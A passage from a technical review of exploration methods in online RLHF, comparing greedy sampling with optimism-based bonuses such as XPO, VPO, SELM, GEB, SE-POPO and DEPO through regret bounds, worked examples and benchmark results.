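To reduce the error in the weights to $\epsilon$, offline learning needs at least $C/\epsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ is the coefficient at the start. The online algorithm needs the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights. With $C$ = 1,000, $R$ = 5 and $\epsilon$ = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 online. These figures leave out constants, which can exceed 280,000 with only ten features, so they compare how the two requirements grow and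 are not realistic estimates of how many labels are needed.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even the online algorithm needs a first batch of about $C$ labels, because with fewer it has too little information about the target to start improving. They suggest collecting more labels early in training, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters. They also propose a variant that takes half of its samples from a fixed distribution designed to be informative. This variant needs only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on $C$, but it is no longer purely greedy.

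### Greedy sampling compared with optimism

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses the same greedy algorithm and removes the eluder dimension from its regret bound. By the bounded-ratio lemma, data from any past policy provide some information about every other candidate policy, so the proof averages the error over all past rounds without measuring how surprising each new pair is. The resulting bound is of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T \log(NT/\delta)$. The corresponding bound for an optimistic algorithm is proportional to $\eta d$, apart from logarithms, and has no exponential factor. It also never exceeds the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, however weak the penalty.

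Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is smaller than the eluder dimension $d$. With $\eta = 1$ and 5,000 rounds, $d$ must exceed about 63. A rich class of reward functions could easily meet that condition, but as the penalty weakens, $e^{2\eta}$ grows exponentially and optimism soon has the better guarantee.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions, for values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate $\eta$. As $\eta$ increased, the greedy policy concentrated on a few actions, sometimes the wrong ones, and optimism eventually did better. The earlier simulation, however, had slightly favoured optimism at $\eta$ = 1. The two simulations used different bonuses, and the learner in the later one saw noisy rewards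 instead of comparisons, so the ranking at small $\eta$ probably depends on these details.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a family of penalties that includes the KL divergence and the mixture of KL and chi-squared used in χPO. In the optimistic scheme, one of two sampling schemes studied, the learner adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and compares responses from the latest two policies. The scheme's regret grows logarithmically for every penalty considered, and with the KL penalty the regret bound has no exponential factor.

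The other scheme needs no uncertainty estimate. It favours responses whose probability would change most if their estimated reward changed, because errors there harm the policy most. With the KL penalty, this sensitivity is proportional to the response's current probability, so favouring these responses means sampling from the current policy. This helps to explain why greedy sampling works well with that penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, however, the scheme samples this way for only 44% to 50% of pairs. For the rest, it compares a response from a version of the policy tilted towards high estimated rewards with one from a version tilted towards low ones. This protects against estimates so wrong that the sensitivity is misleading. The scheme guarantees a shortfall of order $1/T$, but only in the limit of very many labels.

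In simulations with ten actions, the sensitivity-based scheme did best. Greedy sampling was competitive, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the randomness of the regularised policy. The policies came closer to the optimum under the chi-squared mixture than under KL alone, but each penalty defines its own optimum, so this doesn't show that the chi-squared mixture led to higher reward before the penalty.

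### What the regularised objective leaves out

All these regret bounds are based on the regularised objective, so a learner can have low regret while gaining very little reward. In the two-action example, with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, the best policy at β = 1 gives B only 2.7% of the time and scores 0.017 on $J$. The reference policy scores 0.010. A learner that never moved from the reference policy would therefore have a regret of only 0.007 per round, or 7 over 1,000 rounds, even though always giving B would earn far more plain reward.

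A weaker penalty brings $J$ closer to plain reward but weakens the guarantee. At β = 0.05, the factor $e^{\eta}$ is already enormous, and Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO suggests that some exponential dependence on $\eta$ is real. Weak penalties are common in practice. Xiong and colleagues cite a training run whose policy reached a KL divergence above 25 from its starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma limits the divergence of an optimal policy to $\eta$, so an optimal policy that far from its starting point requires an $\eta$ above 25.

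The guarantee also depends on how often the reference policy gives each response. The lemma's lower limit is zero for a response the reference policy never gives, and negligible for one it gives once in a trillion samples. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* compares the learner only with policies that give the same set of responses as the reference policy, and both 2026 analyses assume that the reference policy gives every response with nonzero probability.

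Defenders reply that the regularised objective is the one developers actually use, and that the case for pessimism gives good reasons to keep its penalty. They add that a language model gives every possible string some probability, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling. Good behaviour may also not be very rare. Zhao and colleagues point out that picking the best of several reference responses is competitive with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation, and that reference models can solve most maths problems in several attempts.

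The exponential factors may also be larger than necessary. The original greedy-sampling paper leaves open whether they are needed, and Wang and colleagues have since reduced the worst term for general preferences from $e^{9\eta}$ to $e^{\eta}$. Optimism is also harder to implement, because its bonus requires an uncertainty estimate in every round. For neural networks, developers have only approximations such as reward ensembles, which may not achieve the optimistic bound.

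These answers are convincing when the reference policy gives a good response once every few hundred or few thousand attempts. They are much weaker when the best response is so rare that the first batch is unlikely to contain it or anything like it. The theorems also treat a whole response as a single action. In a task with many steps, a greedy learner may have to pass through several unlikely states before it can try the better action.

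## The case for rewarding the policy for trying uncertain responses

Xie and colleagues argue that when the best response is so rare that greedy sampling may never produce it, the learner has to search for it deliberately. Their method, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds an optimism term to the DPO loss. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the term favours those that try responses of unknown value.

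### How passive exploration gets stuck

The argument starts with a failure of online DPO, which explores passively by drawing both responses in each pair from the current policy. Suppose there is one prompt with two responses, a common one with reward 0.5 and a rare one with reward 1. The reference policy gives the rare response with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$.

Under the regularised objective $J$, the best policy gives the rare response almost every time. Switching to it costs β times the logarithm of its rarity, which is 1/8, and gains nearly 1/2 in reward. Online DPO can nevertheless fail to switch:

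1. The current policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both responses in the first pair are probably the common one.
2. A comparison of a response with itself has the same DPO loss, log 2, under every policy.
3. Training therefore has no reason to change the policy, and the next round starts from the same place.

Only a lucky draw breaks the loop. With probability at least 1/4, the rare response doesn't appear in the first $T$ rounds for any $T$ up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$, and then

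$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\pi_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{8} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi_t \text{ produced so far}$$

The result holds for β below about 0.087. The table shows how quickly the number of rounds grows.

| β | How often the reference policy gives the better response | Rounds the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | about 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

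The theorem is very weak at DPO's usual β of 0.05 if rewards are on this scale. But a larger reward gap has the same effect as a smaller β. If the rare response were better by 5 units instead of 0.5, the problem at β = 0.1 would be as hard as the one in the third row.

The greedy algorithm that draws one response from the reference policy gets stuck in the same way, because the current policy is identical to the reference policy until the rare response is sampled. This is consistent with the algorithm's regret bound, which contains a factor exponential in 1/β.

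Choosing a better reference policy does not solve the exploration problem in general. Any reference policy over $K$ responses gives at least one response a probability of $1/K$ or less. Xie and colleagues assign that response a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0, and show that online DPO can then miss it for $K/2$ rounds, for $K$ up to $e^{1/(8\beta)}$.

These problems are hard partly because they offer no partial credit, so labels on the common responses contain no information about the rare one. But in a language task, a judge may prefer a response that contains half of a good idea, and a passive learner could then improve in steps. Deliberate exploration adds less when such steps are common.

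### The algorithm step by step

XPO also starts with a copy of the reference policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$, a response $y$ from the current policy, and a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which response is better and add the label to the dataset.
3. Replace the current policy with the one that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

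After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies scores highest on $J$, which the designer can estimate with held-out data.

The first term in step 3, weighted by α, is the exploration bonus. Minimising it makes the reference policy's responses as unlikely as the labels allow, and so makes other responses more likely.

In the earlier two-action example, the reference policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. Suppose β is 0.1 and the designer limits the reward gap to 2 units. The first pair is probably A against A, in which case the DPO loss is the same for any estimated gap and the bonus alone determines the estimate. The bonus is lowest when B scores 2 units above A, and the resulting policy gives A only about once in 5 million responses. The second round therefore almost certainly compares B with A.

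Online DPO would take about 50 rounds on average to first compare B with A. If the reference policy gave B one time in a million, online DPO would take about 500,000 rounds, while XPO would still make that comparison in the second round.

If B is one unit better than A, it wins about 73% of their comparisons and the policy keeps giving it. If B is one unit worse, it wins 27%, and the labels soon outweigh the bonus, so the policy returns to A. But the bonus adds another term every round, so XPO occasionally tries B again. With α = 0.01, about 15% of the pairs in a long run would compare B with A. That share falls roughly in proportion to α, so the theory uses a smaller α for longer runs.

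This example depends on drawing $\tilde y$ from the reference policy. After the first round the policy gives almost nothing but B, so two draws from it would compare B with itself, and the judge could never show that B is worse. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. Their guarantee also allows $\tilde y$ to come from other sources, such as any fixed policy or a policy chosen at random from those so far.

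### Why the extra term amounts to optimism

An optimistic learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with its data. It then either earns a high reward or, if that view is wrong, gets informative data. XPO's connection to optimism is less obvious because, unlike other optimistic algorithms, it doesn't add an uncertainty bonus to each reward.

The connection comes from the same rearranged formula that DPO uses. For a reward function $r$ with best policy $\pi_r$, it is

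$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_r(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)} = r(x,\tilde y) - V_r(x), \qquad V_r(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$$

$V_r(x)$ is the highest value of $J$ that any policy can reach on the prompt $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so we can set the average reward of the reference policy's responses to zero. Lowering the probability of these responses then means raising $V_r$. Among the reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one under which some policy can reach a high value. In the two-action example, with A's reward fixed at zero, $V_r$ is about 0 if the two responses score the same and 1.54 if B scores 2 units higher.

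The proof of XPO's guarantee splits a policy's shortfall into two parts. Write $\hat r_t = \beta \log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward that the current policy implies. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(\tilde y)}{\pi^*(\tilde y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t,\; \tilde y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r_t(y) - \hat r_t(\tilde y)\big) - \big(r^*(y) - r^*(\tilde y)\big)\Big]$$

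The first part of the shortfall is large when the current policy still gives the reference policy's responses much more often than the best policy would. The XPO bonus directly lowers this part. The second part is the error in the policy's estimate of how much better its own responses are than the reference policy's. Labels reduce this error because each pair in XPO compares one response of each kind. When online DPO is stuck, the second part is zero and the first accounts for the whole shortfall.

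### What the guarantee requires

Let $N$ be the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest possible reward. With a suitable α, the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns after $T$ rounds satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(NT/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

The *coverability* coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is like the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$, but it measures how well the best possible data distribution, rather than the reference policy, could cover all the candidate policies. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution. If there are only two possible responses, sampling each half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2 even if the reference policy gives one of them only once in a million times.

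XPO gets within $\epsilon$ of the best policy using a number of labels proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. Greedy sampling needs a number proportional to only $1/\epsilon$, but with a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. XPO's bound has no such factor, so its advantage is greatest when the KL penalty is weak (small $\beta$). Shrinking $\beta$ as the number of rounds grows also turns XPO's bound into a guarantee about reward without the KL penalty, which the greedy regret bounds don't readily provide.

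The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The candidate policies include the best one.
- For every candidate policy and response, $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ is at most $V_{\max}/\beta$.
- Each action has a single fixed outcome. This holds for text, where choosing a token simply appends it, but not for a robot on a slippery floor.

The theorem's limit on the ratio allows for responses that are extremely rare under the reference policy, but not for those with zero probability, because the ratio then has no finite limit for any policy that tries them. This restriction qualifies Xie and colleagues' description of XPO as able to explore beyond the support of the initial model.

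Large rewards are a further difficulty because the factor $e^{2R}$ makes the number of labels grow like $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 at $R = 1$ and 485 million at $R = 5$. Xie and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees contain it. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* treats the factor as a weakness of existing online methods, including those with a bonus, and proposes an algorithm to remove it.

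XPO's third step also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Earlier optimistic algorithms with equally general guarantees required solving optimisation problems that are intractable in general. XPO's loss is differentiable, so developers can train a language model on it in the usual way. But the loss is not convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. Retraining after every label would be impractical. A version that collects a large batch of labels before each update reduces the number of updates from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$.

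Optimism uses up labels on bad responses. In the earlier example with 1,000 rare responses, of which only one beats A, $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be about 1,000, and XPO may have to try most of them. Further labels then identify the bad responses that won their first comparison by luck. Trying bad responses is easier to accept when only a judge sees them than when a robot has to carry them out.

### Two similar methods

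Two other teams published similar bonuses in the same week of May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward model instead of the policy. Their method, VPO, fits the reward by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r), \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi J(\pi) \text{ under the reward } r$$

Adding a constant to every reward would raise $J^*$ without changing the fit, so this loss alone has no minimum. Cen and colleagues therefore require that the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ be zero. The value then becomes

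$$J^*(r) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

VPO lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, VPO's bonus has the same form as XPO's.

Changing the sign of the bonus makes VPO pessimistic, which suits training on a fixed dataset. This version raises the probability of familiar responses and favours reward functions under which no policy does very well. Cen and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice science questions with 3,357 preference pairs. DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held steady. A developer could therefore use the optimistic version while collecting labels and the pessimistic one to train the final policy.

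VPO's guarantee for online learning is weaker than XPO's. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, and its regret bound contains the factor $e^{C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the weights. At $C = 1$ and β = 0.05, that factor is 485 million. One likely reason is that VPO draws both responses from the current policy. In the two-action example, its bonus would also make the policy give B almost every time after the first round. Each later pair would have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of including A, so VPO could keep giving B for a very long time even if B is worse.

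*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third method, SELM. It starts from the idea that a reward model should fit the labels and also assign a high reward to the best response it can find. The derivation again leads to the DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses.

SELM differs from XPO mainly in how it updates the reference policy and builds pairs. After each iteration, the newly trained policy becomes the reference policy, so the bonus pushes the policy away from the latest policy's responses rather than the original model's. To build a pair, SELM ranks one new response together with the two responses to the same prompt in an existing preference dataset, and keeps the best and the worst. Even without the bonus, the existing responses can show the policy behaviour it would rarely produce itself.

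Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO also shifts probability from the reference policy's responses to unseen text. They say DPO does this regardless of the text's quality, whereas SELM's bonus mainly suppresses responses with a low implied reward. They later added a regret bound based on Xie and colleagues' proof, but it applies to a version of the algorithm that is closer to XPO than to the version they ran.

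### What the first experiments measured

All three teams compared their bonus with iterative DPO, which has no bonus and collects labels in a few large batches. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are long out of date, so only the difference between training with and without the bonus is still informative. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot test in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's. The win rates are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for the length of the answers.

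| Method and model | Before training | Iterative DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 9.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 8.0% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 8.0% | 22.2% | 22.5% |

Iterative DPO accounts for most of the improvement in every row, adding 10 to 18 points. The bonus adds another 0.3 to 2.1 points.

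The XPO experiment appeared only in the paper's first version. Xie and colleagues ran three iterations of about 20,000 prompts each, with one pair of responses per prompt and another language model as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a second chatbot test, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. On grade-school maths problems, the starting model scored 73.5%, iterative DPO 72.9% and XPO 76.0%. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can move the chatbot scores by three to four points, more than XPO's lead on either chatbot test.

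They also compared XPO with a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, a simple way to explore without a bonus. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval (31.7%) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). XPO used a quarter as many responses.

The XPO experiment departed from the theory in ways that make its small gain hard to interpret. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, a practice Xie and colleagues warn against. The bonus's weight α was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the DPO loss pushes on each response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, 5,000 times the bonus's largest weight. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM with α = 0.0001, ten times XPO's largest value, behaved much like iterative DPO. The two experiments differ in other settings, but the comparison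 makes it doubtful that the bonus caused XPO's lead.

The evidence for SELM is somewhat stronger. Zhang and colleagues tuned the training settings for iterative DPO and reused them for SELM, so the baseline was well tuned. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, and a small model called PairRM ranked the responses. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, the final SELM policy beat the final DPO policy about 54% of the time with Zephyr and 52% with Llama. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, SELM scored 7.61 to DPO's 7.46 with Zephyr and 8.25 to 8.18 with Llama, averaged over three runs. The bonus was less effective when α was too large.

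Cen and colleagues took their DPO figures for Zephyr from Zhang and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the baseline, so VPO's lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence that VPO is better. They also trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise posts and used a larger one as the judge. VPO with α = 0.1 beat online DPO on 45.0% of the summaries and lost on 40.7%, with the rest tied. The result was nearly the same with α = 0.01. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more during training than online DPO's, especially with the larger α. Cen and colleagues suspect that the more varied data slowed learning at first and helped later.

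*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-Based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a method based on counts, an older way to encourage a learner to try what it has seldom seen. It too reports gains on Zephyr and Llama-3 models.

The theorems therefore support a bonus more strongly than these scores do. The theorems apply when the best response is extremely rare and the penalty is weak. The chatbot tests probably meet neither condition, since the starting models already give reasonable answers to most everyday requests. A more direct test would count how often a trained policy gives good responses that its starting model almost never gives, but none of these language-model comparisons reports this.

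## How exploration bonuses can fail, and proposed repairs

Some researchers agree that a learner should search for rare good responses but criticise how XPO, VPO and SELM do it. They argue that the bonus can favour the wrong responses, or that the comparisons collected alongside it can be uninformative.

### A bonus that favours familiar responses

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine the loss behind VPO and SELM, $\mathcal{L}(r) - \kappa J^*(r)$, where κ is the weight of the bonus. With a KL penalty, they show that the bonus disappears:

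1. $J^*(r)$, the highest value of $J$ under the reward $r$, equals $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$.
2. DPO writes the reward as $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
3. The average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference policy's responses is the sum of all the probabilities in $\pi$, which is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the bonus is zero for every policy.

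Other penalties make matters worse. The *alpha-divergences* are a family of penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(u)]$, where $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and

$$f(u) = \frac{u^\alpha - \alpha u - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}$$

The usual KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1. At α = 0 the limit is the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies, and α = 1/2 gives a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. The same substitution turns the bonus into $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u f'(u) - f(u)]$. Its slope with respect to the probability of a response $y$ is

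$$\beta \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

If the current policy gives two responses equally often and α is below 1, the bonus pushes harder towards the one the reference policy gives more often. The bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference policy.

The table shows this for the earlier two-action example, with all values in units of β. Training pushes the bonus up, so only the direction of change down each column matters.

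| How often the policy gives B | Original bonus, KL | Original bonus, Hellinger | XPO's bonus | One of the repaired bonuses, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.45 | 0.64 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0 | −1.60 | 4.50 | −0.02 |

The repair, called the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), replaces the reward inside the bonus with one that may also depend on the reference policy's probabilities. In effect, the designer can then replace the ratio $u$ with any function of the policy's probabilities that stays above α and falls as $\pi$ rises. With the KL penalty, the bonus simplifies to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u]$ plus a constant. Choosing $u = 2 - \pi$ gives the last column of the table. The slope for each response is then $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, so the bonus pushes down hardest on the responses the reference policy gives most often.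 Li and colleagues prove that every bonus satisfying their conditions has this property, but they don't prove a bound on regret or the number of labels.

The criticism applies less to the methods in use than to one way of writing their theory. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and writing the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ chooses that constant so that the highest value of $J$, which the bonus is supposed to raise, is zero. VPO sets the constant with its calibration policy instead, so its bonus still has an effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses used in practice do encourage exploration, and XPO's term is a special case of theirs, with $u = 1 - \log \pi$. They add that the adaptations behind those losses do not extend beyond the KL penalty. But setting the constant with another policy's average reward does extend to other penalties. For any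 convex $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the highest value of $J$ minus the reference policy's average reward is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(u-1)f'(u) - f(u)]$, where $u$ now denotes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This difference is zero at the reference policy and never negative elsewhere.

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chat prompts for three rounds, with five repetitions, and used a reward model as the judge. GEB beat plain DPO in all 18 combinations of model, penalty and version, and 13 of the differences had a p-value below 0.05. With the KL penalty, the three versions of GEB raised the average win rate against the starting model from 77.5% to about 80% for Mistral, and from 72.9% to about 74% for Llama. In single runs with the KL penalty, the best version of GEB led the best of XPO, VPO and SELM by 1.3 points for Mistral and 0.8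 for Llama.

A test on harder problems produced larger gains. Li and colleagues removed all the maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000 for training. They measured the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, this share was 57.8% with DPO and between 64.6% and 65.8% with GEB. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it was 23.2% with DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% with GEB. This fits the theory that a bonus helps most when good responses are rare. But the test did not include XPO, VPO or SELM, so one of those older bonuses might have done equally well.

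### Comparisons that miss the important uncertainty

Even with a sound exploration bonus, a learner can compare the wrong responses. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove this for VPO with three actions. Action A has a reward of 1, B and C have a reward of 0, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/3. VPO measures rewards relative to a calibration policy, which chooses A more than half the time.

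Suppose the first pair doesn't include A, which happens 4 times in 9. The labels then contain no information about A, and VPO's bonus favors a large gap in reward between the policy's responses and the calibration policy's. The fit therefore gives A the lowest possible reward and B or C the highest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the policy now produces A less than once in 22,000 draws. VPO draws both responses in each pair from this policy, so it keeps comparing B and C and learns nothing about how they compare with A.

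With probability at least 16%, every policy after the first falls short by at least 1/2 for about 11,000 rounds, and for 243 million rounds at β = 0.05. The problem would be easy without the bonus, because two draws from the reference policy would compare A with another action 44% of the time. However, the theorem requires a calibration policy that favours the best action, so it doesn't cover the natural choice, the reference policy, which here chooses A only a third of the time.

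Drawing one response from the reference policy, as XPO does, avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose a bad response is worth 0, a good one 8 and the best one 10, and the reference policy gives the bad response 99.98% of the time. Almost every comparison is then against the bad response, which loses to each of the others more than 99.9% of the time. As long as it loses every comparison with them, an optimistic fit gives the other two the same maximal reward, and the policy splits evenly between them. At β = 0.1, this leaves $J$ about 0.93 below its maximum. The theorem guarantees a loss of only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64, but for up to 10,000 rounds.

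Li and Yan's repair changes what the learner measures rewards against. In each round:

1. The learner draws one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and a judge compares them.
2. The learner refits the reward with a bonus for the highest achievable value, measured relative to the current policy's average reward.
3. The next policy is the best one for that reward.

The bonus now favours actions that might be much better than what the learner already does, and the next comparison tests whether they are. In the second example, once the policy splits between the good and the best response, about half of the pairs compare the two, and the best response wins 88% of those comparisons.

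For $T$ rounds, the regret grows in proportion to

$$\kappa^{\beta}\; T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

plus a term that does not grow as a power of $T$. Here κ is no longer a bonus weight but measures how strongly the reference policy disfavours clearly better actions. The remaining factors are polynomial in the number of actions and the reward range. With κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, $\kappa^\beta$ is only 2.5, and the exponent of $T$ is 0.52. Earlier bounds have the better exponent of 0.5 but contain factors exponential in the reward range or in $1/\beta$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing those factors always requires a slower rate in $T$.

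The bound as it stands is not useful for a language model, because it contains the square of the number of actions and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The analysis also leaves out prompts and any similarity between responses, and Li and Yan ran no experiments.

### Comparisons with a very bad response

The example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10 illustrates a wider problem with Bradley-Terry labels. Suppose two responses differ in reward by one unit, and a judge compares each of them only with a much worse third response. The next table shows how often each wins. The last column gives the number of labels per response needed for the difference between their win rates to reach two standard errors.

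| Lead over the bad response | Win rates | Labels needed per response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 units | 73.1% and 88.1% | 54 |
| 3 and 4 units | 95.3% and 98.2% | 290 |
| 5 and 6 units | 99.33% and 99.75% | 2,000 |
| 10 and 11 units | 99.9955% and 99.9983% | 300,000 |

Comparing the two responses with each other would take about 15 labels in every row.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to this effect. An error in a predicted win rate translates into an error in the reward gap $z$ of roughly

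$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{win-rate error}}{\sigma'(z)}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

The slope $\sigma'(z)$ is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.0066 at 5 units and 0.000045 at 10. Large gaps are realistic, for instance when a question has a single correct answer that judges nearly always recognise.

SE-POPO changes the bonus to reward a high predicted win rate against an opponent policy instead of a high predicted reward. It also updates the opponent, which starts as the reference policy, by replacing it after each block of rounds with the policy learned in that block.

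Suppose the reference policy's responses are worth 0 and the best response is worth 10. In the first block, the learner can't tell a 9 from a 10, but it only needs to get within five percentage points of the best possible win rate. That means winning about 95% of the time, which takes a response worth about 3. That response becomes the next opponent, and the next two blocks reach about 6 and then 9. By then, the remaining differences are small enough for labels to measure well. Chen and colleagues prove that once the opponent is good enough, a shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times the shortfall in win rate, where $R$ is the range of rewards. The method needs about $R$ blocks.

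To get within ε of the best reward, SE-POPO needs a number of labels proportional to $R^7/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of features. At $R = 5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while the factor $e^{4R}$ in XPO's guarantee is about 485 million. The main proof assumes that win rates are weighted sums of features and that β shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds.

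Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version because the full bonus requires fresh responses from the policy during every update, which was too slow. They kept only the part that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. This part resembles XPO's term, and their theory still covers it if β is small. After three rounds of training a Llama-3-8B model, SE-POPO scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO. On held-out prompts, scored by the reward model that had judged the training pairs, the win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%, in the same order. The paper reports no repeated runs. XPO and SE-POPO also made responses slightly longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

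### A bonus that ignores how much data exists

XPO's bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, regardless of which alternatives judges have already compared many times. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object to bonuses of this kind because the theory defines them as averages over the current policy's responses, and these averages are hard to estimate when past comparisons cover only a few kinds of response. A policy may then abandon a good kind of response after a few unlucky labels and take many rounds to return to it.

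Their method, DEPO, measures how well past comparisons cover each new one. It describes a response by averaging the reference model's internal activations over its tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. Let $\psi$ be the difference between two such descriptions. After $t$ comparisons, the uncertainty about a new pair is

$$b_t = \gamma_t \sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

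For example, suppose B differs from A only by one unit in one feature, and C differs from A only by one unit in another. If judges have compared A with B 500 times and A with C twice, and λ = 1, the square root is 0.045 for B and 0.58 for C. DEPO adds $b_t$ to the estimated reward gap before converting it to a win rate, so it raises the gap much more for C than for B.

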